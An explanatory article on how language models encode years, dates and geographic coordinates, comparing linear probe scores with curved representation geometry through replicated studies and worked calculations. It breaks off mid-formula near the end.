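# Linear and curved encodings of years, dates and coordinates in language models

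## What it means for a year or a place to be encoded in a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. Interpretability researchers have found that these numbers carry information about when things happened and where places are, although the models learned only to predict text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known examples: calendar months form a circle, historical years form a smooth curve, and weighted sums of the numbers give the latitude and longitude of cities. Much of the disagreement about these findings arises because different authors use the word "linear" for different properties.

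### From a song title to a predicted year

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looks for dates inside Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, using a dataset of 31,321 titles of songs, films and books. One of them is "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The model splits the title into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a vector, of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. Gurnee and Tegmark kept the activation of the last token of each title, by which point the model has processed the whole title. The song came out in 1975, so its entry in the data pairs one activation with the number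 1975.

A linear probe is a regression from activations to such numbers. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, then sums the results and a constant: predicted year = w·h + b. To find the weights w, Gurnee and Tegmark minimised the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on the size of the weights (a "ridge" penalty). Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of free weights can fit its training examples by accident. For places, they did the same with two targets, latitude and longitude. The researcher chooses the target. Modell (2026) points out in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that a standard regression probe takes a fixed feature as its target, here the calendar year as a plain number.

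The usual score is R², computed on titles that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true years from their mean)

A probe that always guesses the mean year has an R² of about 0, and a perfect one has an R² of 1. If release years were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, their standard deviation would be about 20 years, and even an R² of 0.9 would leave a typical error of more than six years.

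Principal components are computed from the same activations without labels, so they need not correspond to time. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several components separated types of entity, which explains why a few components gave a probe too little information to predict from.

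### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who writes that a model "linearly represents" release years may be making any of these claims:

- The readout claim: some weighted sum of the numbers in the activation gives the year to a good approximation.
- The straight-line claim: as the year increases and everything else stays the same, the activation moves along one straight direction.
- The use claim: later layers compute with the position along that direction, so that shifting it shifts the model's output as a different year would.

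A test R² is evidence about the readout claim only. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, in a study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already holds, and a linear probe for that count reached an R² of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance.

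*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the R² of a linear regression to test whether years form a linear structure in a one-dimensional subspace. That regression would also score well on the character-count curve, so a high R² doesn't show that the years lie along a straight line. The paper also defines a measure that does bear on straightness, based on whether most of the steps from each year's average activation to the next year's point in the same direction.

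Even where the straight-line claim holds, the probe's weights need not point along the line. Suppose an activation has only two entries and stores a year t and an unrelated quantity s as (t, t + s). When the year goes up by one and s stays fixed, the activation moves by (1, 1). The weights that recover the year exactly are (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Adding (1, 0) to the activation to represent a later year would raise t by one but also lower s by one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A probe maps activations to numbers, a displacement is a step between activations, and the two change in different ways when the coordinates of the activation space change. Both are stored as lists of the same length, which is presumably why people confuse them.

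Showing that a model uses an encoding requires an experiment on the running model. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that their probes' good predictions do not imply that the model uses the information, since a probe's direction may be a combination of simpler features that the model does use. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the "formation" of a representation from its "use" and find that the literature often conflates them. They also argue that claims about either cannot be true or false in general and must specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They show why the feature matters with a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it held the current player's stone or the opponent's were 99%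 accurate.

### Uneven spacing, bending and closing

Stating the straight-line claim exactly requires two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a shape is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it, which is one for any curve and two for any surface. The spanned dimension, which Gurnee and colleagues call the extrinsic dimension, is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape. This subspace need not pass through zero. For a straight wire, both dimensions are one. Bending the wire into a hook raises its spanned dimension to two but leaves its intrinsic dimension at one.

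In the simplest encoding of years, each additional year moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction, like evenly spaced marks on a ruler. Actual encodings can differ from this in several ways.

A model might space years unevenly along a straight line, for example by giving recent centuries more of its length than ancient ones. The encoding is still one-dimensional, but a linear probe scores lower because a weighted sum cannot undo the stretching. If t runs evenly from 0 to 1 over some period and the position on the line is t², the later half of the period takes up three quarters of the length. The best linear readout of t then has an R² of 0.94, even though the years are in perfect order.

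The same years can also lie on a curve, such as the points (t, t²) in a plane, which trace part of a parabola with intrinsic dimension one and spanned dimension two. The first coordinate is t, so a linear readout recovers the year exactly and R² is 1. The encoding that spans only one dimension has the lower R² of the two, so ranking encodings by R² would put them in the wrong order.

The line can also close into a loop, as it would for months. A loop spans at least two dimensions, because it cannot lie along a straight line without folding back on itself. Closing the line also makes a linear readout of the number less accurate, because December and January are neighbours on the loop but eleven apart as numbers. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the best linear readout of the month's number has an R² of only about 0.63.

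*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) relates these shapes to the quantities they encode. If each value of a quantity has exactly one direction in activation space, and nearby values have nearby directions, then the shape must have the same topology as the quantity. A stretch of years gives an open curve, the yearly cycle gives a loop, and a set of separate values gives separate points. The argument does not determine how many dimensions an open curve of years will span, because curves with the same topology can bend in different ways.

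It can be hard to tell from a plot whether a curve is merely bent or closes into a loop. Engels, Michaud and colleagues plotted the years of the twentieth century from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on two principal components and described the arrangement as circular in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Modell and colleagues plotted the same years on three components and described a one-dimensional curve that weaves through the space. The second description seems better, since a circle would place 1999 next to 1900, and those years are 99 years apart.

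A place is specified by two numbers, latitude and longitude, so the baseline encoding is a flat map, which has intrinsic dimension two and spans two dimensions. A globe also has intrinsic dimension two but spans three. The claim that latitude alone has a one-dimensional encoding means that moving north shifts the activation along the same straight direction from any place on the map.

Noise in measured activations spreads in every direction, so in practice researchers estimate the spanned dimension by counting the principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. The character-count study used 95%, and a higher threshold would give a larger count. The components left out may not be only noise. Chris Olah warns in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a shape may look clean on its early components and still depend on later ones for the correct distances between its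 points.

### How an encoding in several dimensions can count as linear

Olah's July 2024 note, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", was partly a reply to an earlier version of the paper by Engels and colleagues. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents. Olah concedes that Anthropic's earlier definition, on which features "correspond to directions in activation space", conflated two ideas: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He prefers to reserve "linear" for the mathematical behaviour, which has two parts. Features combine by addition, so an activation is the sum of the contributions of all the features present in the text, and a feature that is more strongly present makes the same contribution at a larger scale. Neither part requires a feature to be one-dimensional.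 Olah asks readers to treat the note as a colleague's preliminary thoughts, but its distinction has held up well.

Modell and colleagues write the wider version as a formula. The activation for an input x is

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ(x) v(x)

with one term for each feature present. In each term ρ is a strength and v is a unit vector inside that feature's own small subspace. The narrow version is the special case in which v never changes. For the song, one term might stand for its being a song, another for its performer and another for its date. If the date's v is fixed, only the strength is left to carry the year, and 1990 has to be "more" of whatever 1975 is. If v can turn, the year can sit in the angle, and the strength is free to say how firmly a date is present at all. Engels and colleagues saw something of this kind in their circles of days, months and years. The first principal component was usually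 an "intensity" direction that set the radius, and the circle appeared on the second and third.

Engels and colleagues adopt the same division in their introduction. The linear representation hypothesis, they write, has historically claimed both that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the part about lines. The circles in their paper are "linear" in that a low-dimensional flat subspace contains them, and "non-linear" in that this subspace has more than one dimension. (Their formal test asks whether a multi-dimensional feature splits into independent or never co-occurring parts, and they suggest latitude and longitude as a pair that might split.)

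The vocabulary has not settled since. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the circles of days and months as counterexamples to linear representation, but the definition it proposes requires only that some linear map take the activation close enough to a chosen target. Engels and colleagues fitted such a map from activations to the points (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the weekday. The weekday circle should count as linear when the target is that pair of numbers, although a linear map from a circle would recover α itself poorly. Readers therefore need to know the target to interpret a claim that something is "linearly represented".

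A curve drawn through a model's activations may not be one continuous feature. Olah suggests that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence that it is. Engels and colleagues tried such phrases on Mistral 7B, another open model, and found that "very early" and "very late" versions of a weekday shifted towards the neighbouring days. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that moving activations around the weekday circle changed the model's behaviour in steps, with seven stable positions at the weekdays, and that neither time of day nor natural text filled the space between them. This test is more convincing because it examines how the model responds as well as where points fall in a projection. A smooth line through one hundred averages for 1900 to 1999 may likewise not be one continuous feature.

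### Written years and things that have a date

A model can read the year directly from the text "1987", but it has to recall the year of a song from the title, which contains no date. GPT-2 small has single tokens for many written years, whereas Llama-2 splits numbers into digits, so at the last token of "1987", the 7, the model has to bring in the other digits from earlier tokens. The same characters can also be a price or a count, and their encoding may share parts with the encoding of numbers in general. For song titles, Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work that locates such recall in the early-to-middle layers, typically at the last token of the name. The activation there also holds other information the model has stored about the song, such as its performer and genre, much of which correlates with the date.

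Gurnee and Tegmark probed names and headlines, while the curve of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small and the regressions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning* come from written years. The regressions cover 1990 to 2024 in three date formats and five languages. This difference in material, along with the difference in models, may explain some of the apparent conflict between accurate linear readouts and curved shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports that the shapes for temporal expressions also depend on the task and the prompt. A curve through the tokens "1900" to "1999" in one model is therefore weak evidence about how another model stores the release dates of songs, and vice versa.

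## Fitting a linear probe for time and place

This section follows Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment step by step because several later studies of dates and coordinates reuse its data or procedure. The experiment involves many small choices about names, targets, penalties and test items, and some of them can change R² by more than a tenfold increase in model size does.

### Choosing the names

For space, Gurnee and Tegmark assembled 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, each with a latitude and longitude. For time, they used 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

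Most of these names probably appear many times in a model's training data. World places and works of entertainment needed at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years to be included, and the historical figures are the 350 most famous who died in each decade. Less well-known names would presumably lower the scores. The New York set comes from a city register of places such as schools, churches and public housing, and the probes did worst on it. The world set comes from English Wikipedia, which favours English-speaking countries. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it includes more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. R² counts every name equally, so clusters like this affect both the fit and the score.

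The wording of a name matters too. About a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reworded these in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, where they took the activation, would not be the name of a state. The model still processes "Iowa", though, and can carry that information forward to later tokens. Other studies included more location information in the input. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, attached the administrative district to each city's name, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) used strings such as "Manhattan, United States". With such strings, a probe can locate a city approximately even if the activation records only which country or district the text mentions.

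### From activations to weights

For n names and last-token activations of d numbers, each layer gives a table A with n rows and d columns. The targets form a second table Y, with one column for a date or two for latitude and longitude. The ridge probe is the set of weights

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where λ sets the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The formula omits the constant b, but centring the activations and targets first has the same effect.

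The penalty shrinks the probe's weights most along the directions in which the activations vary least. Along each principal component of A, ridge regression multiplies the weight that an unpenalised regression would choose by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared activations along that component. A component with s² = 9λ keeps 90% of its weight, and one with s² = λ/9 keeps 10%. The probe therefore misses a date stored along a low-variance direction if λ is too large, and fits noise if λ is too small. Because s² grows with the number of names and the scale of the activations, a penalty that suits one layer or dataset may not suit another.

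Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tuned λ separately, by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training names. For each candidate λ, they predicted each name's value with a probe fitted to all the other names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did the same for 29 values of λ between 0.01 and 100,000. A fixed λ, or a short list of candidates, could make one model look worse than another only because the λ used suited it less well.

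The split between training and test names needs similar care. The text for a song includes its artist, so if some Queen songs are in the training set, a probe can learn from their labels that "Queen" means the 1970s and 1980s and then date the remaining ones correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works on the same side of the split, and did the same for New York buildings in one complex, such as a university or an airport. (They chose λ by leaving out one song at a time, which doesn't keep an artist's songs together, so the penalty may be slightly too light for unfamiliar artists. That would lower the test score a little, if anything.) The main split didn't group world places in a comparable way, so the training set contained other places from almost every test country. They checked the effect of such overlap separately by holding out whole countries and decades.

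### Sample size and width

A probe on Llama-2 has thousands of weights per target, and the datasets have tens of thousands of names, which is enough to fit the probe but not by a wide margin. Modell warns that his own probing method needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for the most advanced models. For smaller datasets, he suggests reducing the activations to their leading principal components.

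A wider network can raise a probe's score even on unseen data. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated an untrained network with random weights, whose inputs depended smoothly on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. This result doesn't carry over directly to place names, since the spelling of "Los Angeles" is not a smooth function of its latitude. It does mean a fair comparison between models should hold the number of dimensions constant. Barenholtz kept 300 principal components from each model, and Llama-2-7b still scored well above the smaller Pythia-2.8B (0.86 against 0.74 for latitude), so width does not explain that gap.

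Averaging activations before the fit can also raise the score. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* fits its regression to activations averaged over several examples of each written year. Averaging removes much of the variation that makes single titles hard to date, so an R² from that regression is not comparable with one from a regression on single titles.

### Three measures of success

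Besides R², Gurnee and Tegmark computed Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on whether the predictions come in the right order. They also defined a "proximity error" for each name. For Boston, it is the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to the real Boston than Boston's own predicted position. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. They added this measure because a 500 km error is much more serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

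R² and proximity error do not always improve together. On world places, Llama-2-70b had a higher R² than Llama-2-7b (0.911 against 0.881), but both had a proximity error of 0.071 when averaged over countries. That average weights small and large countries equally, which may partly explain the mismatch.

R² also depends heavily on the range of the target. Llama-2-7b had almost the same R² for historical figures (0.785) and entertainment (0.788). Barenholtz found that half of the death years predicted from the same model were wrong by more than 95 years, whereas an R² of 0.788 would correspond to a typical error of about nine years for evenly spread release dates. In one of Barenholtz's tests on world places, R² was about 0.9, but half of the predictions were off by more than about 760 km. A probe that put every site in New York at the centre of the city would have an R² of 0 but be off by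 a few tens of kilometres at most.

The scale of the target matters as well as its range. Squared error penalises one miss of 200 years as much as a hundred misses of 20 years, so ancient figures can strongly influence a probe for death years even though far more of the famous people lived recently. Predicting the logarithm of a figure's distance from the present would give more weight to recent centuries and produce a different R² from the same activations. *The Other Mind* (2025) includes a logarithmic target of this kind, with probes on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models that predict distances between pairs of years. Those scores don't measure whether a weighted sum can give the calendar year.

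Squared error causes a problem for longitude because it treats 180° east and 180° west, which are the same meridian, as 360 degrees apart. Chen and colleagues replaced it with distance over the surface of the globe when fitting linear probes to GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the same activations, squared error produced shapeless blobs of cities in which China and Japan overlapped, while globe distance separated the countries and placed them roughly in their real positions.

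### The scores of 2023

The table shows R² on unseen names for the three Llama-2 models, at a layer 60% of the way through each. Each cell lists the linear probe's score first, then the score of a small neural network trained on the same activations.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
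| New York City | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

Scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which fits earlier findings about where models recall facts. Modell saw the same rise when he refitted probes to release dates and US places in Llama-2-7b. Choosing the best layer by its test score would slightly inflate the probe's reported score. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided this in their table by fixing the depth, and Barenholtz by choosing the layer on validation data split from the training set.

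Larger models did better on every dataset. The six Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Later work by Godey and colleagues, cited in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025), supports them. It found that probe performance across a range of smaller models correlated with the amount of geographical information in the training data.

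New York is the weakest result, and it gives little evidence that the models have a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark saw some promise in it because the largest model gained the most there in relative terms, and they suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates without a language model, using counts of two- to four-character sequences in the names, and reached an R² of 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37). Llama-2-7b scores below that interval and Llama-2-70b scores within it. Borough names and numbers in the strings may be enough to explain both models' scores.

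Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text around each name. Asking for the fact directly, as in "What was the release date of" followed by the title, made almost no difference, and neither did hinting that a place was in the United States or New York. They had expected something like this, since a model that predicts text must be ready for any question that might follow a name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, probably because it interferes with assembling the name from its tokens, but the drop was smaller. For headlines, adding a full stop and taking the activation there improved the score notably, so the headline scores in the table understate what a linear probe can recover.

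### Reruns in 2026

Barenholtz ran the closest replication, using the released names and the original split. His probes on Llama-2-7b closely reproduced Gurnee and Tegmark's scores, reaching 0.87 for coordinates (originally 0.88) and 0.78 for year of death (originally 0.79). His probes on Pythia-2.8B reached 0.74 and 0.70.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 newer models from five families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. They found R² values from 0.43 to 0.68 for latitude and longitude, and values near zero when they shuffled the labels. This is good evidence that some geographical information is linearly readable in all 17 models, but poor evidence of how much, because the study used only 45 cities. Each probe had about 36 training examples for activations at least a thousand numbers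 wide. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.46 for latitude and 0.64 for longitude, well below the 0.88 of the older Llama-2-7b, but this probably does not mean that the newer model has learned less geography.

The small sample probably also hides any effect of model size. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.53 and 0.67, and Llama-3.1-70B, with over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 0.56 and 0.67. Major cities may also be too easy a test to distinguish the two models. Wu and colleagues argue that the world map is robust because decoding involves none of the arbitrary choices that affect steering experiments. Their argument seems right about whether the information is present, but R² still depends a great deal on the choice of names.

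None of these reruns covers the release dates of songs, films and books on a model newer than Llama-2.

### The case for "linear"

Gurnee and Tegmark offered two arguments that the encoding itself is linear. For the first, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to predict the same targets. If a model stored dates in a form that could not be recovered with a weighted sum, this network should do clearly better than the linear probe. In the table, its largest gain is 0.020, and it does worse in 9 of the 18 comparisons.

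Some of those losses reflect the network more than the encoding. A network of this kind can imitate a linear probe closely, so its shortfall of 0.097 on headlines with Llama-2-7b must come from the difficulty of fitting about a million weights to fewer than 28,389 examples. The results for world places suggest that the linear probe does miss some information. The network's gains there are small, but they appear in all three models and remove between 13% and 19% of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained. Chen and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones on GPT-Neo and on DeBERTa-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a different family. They used another error measure and averaged the activations over all tokens, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes provides evidence only about the readout claim,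 not the straight-line claim.

For the second argument, Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto their k leading principal components and fitted probes with only k weights per target. As k increased, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They inferred that time and place account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components. They also inferred that the probe needs its other weights to convert the model's own coordinates into years or degrees.

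The first half of that inference is reasonable, but part of the gap is arithmetic. R² behaves like a squared correlation, so a probe whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true years has an R² of about 0.25 at best. The rest of the gap is compatible with several shapes of encoding. For example, if the leading components held the years in order but unevenly spaced, rank correlation would be high from the start and R² would lag. Further components that bend with the date would then let a weighted sum even out the spacing, and such an encoding is curved. Barenholtz's figures give an upper limit on the number of components the readout needs. With 300 of Llama-2-7b's 4,096 dimensions, R² was 0.86 for latitude, 0.87 for longitude and 0.76 for year of death, compared with 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 with all of them. These figures don't show how many of the 300 vary with the date itself.

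Gurnee and Tegmark worded their conclusion more carefully than some later papers that cite it. They took the neural-network comparison as strong evidence that models' representations of space and time are linear, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". In the abstract of their 2023 paper, however, they state without this hedge that the models learn linear representations. De Sabbata and colleagues read the result as "at least partially linear".

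A linear probe that predicts latitude well doesn't show that latitude is the model's own coordinate. Modell searched for the functions of date or position that a linear probe could predict best, instead of fixing the target in advance. For release dates, the best function was very close to the year itself. For US places, one function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. In both datasets, a linear probe could also predict many other functions.

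Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that models use something more complicated than a line, a "discretized hierarchical mesh" in which each place or date is a weighted combination of the nearest reference points at several levels of detail. For a song from 1975, a model might combine a direction for the 1970s with directions for a few neighbouring years. A linear probe could still recover the year by giving each reference point a suitable weight, even though the encoding would span many dimensions.

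## Why a straight readout succeeds on a curved encoding

A linear probe needs one direction along which the activations move fairly steadily as the quantity grows. If the encoding also bends in other directions, the probe can give them zero weight and lose little accuracy. This is how the character-count probe in Claude 3.5 Haiku could reach an R² of 0.985 on a curve that spans six principal components. For a circular arc, we can calculate exactly how much an encoding can bend while a linear probe still scores highly. The figures below for arcs and lines come from direct calculation, not from any paper, and assume noiseless activations.

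### The score on an arc

Suppose we rescale the years 1900 to 2000 linearly to a variable x that runs from −1 to 1, with 1950 at x = 0, and place each year at the point (sin kx, cos kx) on a circle of radius one. The years then span an arc of 2k radians, so k = π/2 gives a half circle, and k = π gives a full circle on which 1900 and 2000 share the same point.

The coordinate cos kx has the same value for x and −x. It therefore has no correlation with x, and the best linear probe ignores it. The prediction is a multiple of sin kx alone, with

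R² = E[x sin kx]² / (E[x²] · E[sin² kx])

where E is the average over all years. On the half circle, E[x sin kx] is 4/π², E[x²] is 1/3 and E[sin² kx] is 1/2, so R² is 96/π⁴, or 0.986. Three quarters of a circle gives about 0.90. The cut full circle gives 6/π², or 0.61, close to the 0.63 for twelve months on a circle.

The next table lists the residuals, as predicted year minus true year. Years before 1950 have the same errors with the opposite sign.

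| True year | Half circle (R² 0.986) | Three quarters (R² 0.90) | Full circle (R² 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | +2.5 | +6.0 | +8.7 |
| 1970 | +3.8 | +8.5 | +10.3 |
| 1980 | +2.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| 1990 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −21.3 |
| 2000 | −9.5 | −25.1 | −50.0 |

On the half circle, the probe puts every year in the right order, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.5 years. The years 1900 and 2000 sit at opposite ends of a diameter and the years between them curve out to one side, but anyone who saw only the score would think they all lay almost on a line. An arc longer than a half circle folds back. On three quarters of a circle, the predictions rise until about 1983 and then fall, which produces obvious errors such as predicting 1975 for the year 2000.

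With real activations, noise can hide the smaller pattern. An R² of 0.79 for release dates corresponds to a typical error of about nine years, so a scatter plot of single titles would not reveal a bend of three or four years. Averaging the errors for each year would reveal it. Modell used about 14,750 test titles from 70 years, roughly 210 per year, and the mean of 210 errors of that size is accurate to about 0.6 years.

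The plot of mean errors can be misread, because noise also pulls predictions towards the average year. With an R² of 0.79, a title 35 years from the average gets a prediction about seven years too close to it, even if the encoding is perfectly straight. The mean errors then fall on a sloping straight line, and only a departure from that line is a sign that the readout bends.

A clear departure from a linear fit can have more than one cause. Suppose a model places the years on a straight line at the positions sin(πx/2), which crowds them together at both ends of the century. A linear probe makes the same predictions on this line as on the half circle, with the same residuals and R² of 0.986, because the half circle adds only a cosine coordinate, to which the probe gives no weight.

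### A straight line that scores lower

Uneven spacing alone can reduce a linear probe's accuracy more than a half-circle shape does. Suppose the years 1900 to 1999 lie on a straight line at the positions log(2019 − year), so that recent years are further apart. Modell and colleagues fitted this spacing to the years in GPT-2 small, although along a curve. On the straight line, a linear probe for the year has an R² of 0.95. Its estimates are twelve years too late for 1900, six years too early for 1950 and seventeen years too late for 1999.

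A rule that classified an encoding as one-dimensional when its R² exceeded 0.97 would therefore accept the half circle and reject the line. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the parabola described earlier has an R² of 1.

Measured encodings show a similar mismatch between score and shape. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports high linear-probe scores on every task it tried, in three models. For bracket depth and the column index of a table, the first principal component held more than 90% of the variance in the middle to late layers. For the size of a number it held only 40–62%, and the encoding needed four or five components. (The bracket result has a caveat of its own: the probe did not carry over reliably to kinds of bracket that it had not seen.)

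An encoding can be curved even when its first principal component holds 90% of the variance. For a 140-degree arc, the first component holds just over 90%, and a linear readout of position along the arc has an R² of 0.995. For a half circle, the first component holds 84%.

### What a nonlinear probe can add

Gurnee and Tegmark argued that the encoding was linear because a neural network raised R² by no more than 0.020 over their linear probe. But a flexible probe can add at most the variance that the linear probe missed. On the half circle, the linear probe misses only 0.014 of the variance, so even a perfect probe with perfect data could add no more than that. Their comparison would therefore have given much the same result if the dates had lain on such an arc.

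The gain from a flexible probe doesn't track the encoding's dimension. It is zero on the parabola but 0.05 on the logarithmic line, even though the line is one-dimensional. A flexible probe corrects any mismatch between the year and the best weighted sum, and uneven spacing causes such a mismatch as easily as bending does.

On some curved encodings, a nonlinear probe would clearly outperform a linear one. Suppose each activation on the half circle also has a strength that multiplies both coordinates and varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 across titles. The angle still encodes the year, so a nonlinear probe can recover it exactly from the ratio of the coordinates. A linear probe cannot compute this ratio, and its R² falls to 0.91. A small gain from using a nonlinear probe is therefore some evidence against this kind of encoding, but not against curvature in general.

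### Removing the direction and probing again

Another common test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and fit a second linear probe. The second probe can fail even when the quantity occupies more than one direction. On the half circle, deleting the sine coordinate leaves cos(πx/2), which is even in x, so its correlation with x is zero and the second probe has an R² of zero.

The remaining coordinate still gives the exact distance from 1950, so 1975 can be told apart from 1960 and 2000, but not from 1925. A nonlinear probe for the year also scores zero in this case, because the earlier and later years at any given distance are equally likely, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is therefore always 1950. The failure comes from choosing the year as the target.

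The same test can also overcount dimensions. In the earlier example, the activation is (t, t + s), where t is the year and s is unrelated to it. The year moves this activation along a single straight direction, but the best probe uses only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves t + s. If t and s have equal variance, a second probe still reads the year with an R² of 0.5, and a researcher who counted successful probes would call the encoding two-dimensional.

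Researchers who remove concepts from activations know that linear removal can leave nonlinear information behind. LEACE, a removal method from 2023, guarantees that no linear predictor can afterwards beat the best constant guess. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses this guarantee as its standard for linear leakage and trains a separate nonlinear probe to measure what is left. *MANCE* (2026) says LEACE targets linearly decodable information and lists other methods for the nonlinear part.

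Those other methods do not fully solve the problem. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) trained a removal procedure against one family of nonlinear predictors. It stopped predictors from that family, but different nonlinear predictors could still recover the concept. They concluded that exhaustively removing a nonlinearly encoded concept was an open problem. A successful removal therefore shows only that a given class of predictors can no longer recover the concept. For the half circle, linear predictors fail after a single removal step.

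### Probing for other functions of the year

The better remedy is to probe the activations for something other than the year. On the half circle, a linear probe for x², the squared distance from 1950, uses the cosine coordinate and reaches an R² of 0.997, which is higher than the score for the year itself. On an evenly spaced straight line, the same probe scores zero because its output can only rise or fall along the line, while x² falls until 1950 and then rises.

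| Encoding | Dimensions spanned | R² for the year | Most a nonlinear probe can add | R² for squared distance from mid-century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, even spacing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line, logarithmic spacing | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Parabola | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half circle | 2 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.997 |
| Full circle, cut | 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

The logarithmic line scores slightly above zero for the squared distance, so a non-zero score for one extra function doesn't prove that an encoding is curved. A stricter test is to fit a linear probe for each of several functions of the year that are uncorrelated with one another, as x and x² are here, and add up their R² values. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the average activations for each year span. On a straight line, the average of any weighted sum of the activations is a scaled copy of the same function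 of the year, so the total is at most 1. The two scores add up to just under 1 for the logarithmic line and 1.98 for the half circle.

The sum is only a lower limit, because noise reduces every R². The scores for an encoding that spans two dimensions may therefore add up to less than 1. If some years have many more titles than others, x and x² will usually be correlated, and the researcher has to subtract the overlap before adding the scores.

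Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, automates the search for such functions. It fits the target function and the weights together, by minimising

Σ (f(z) − w·h − b)² + a penalty on the weights + a penalty on the roughness of f

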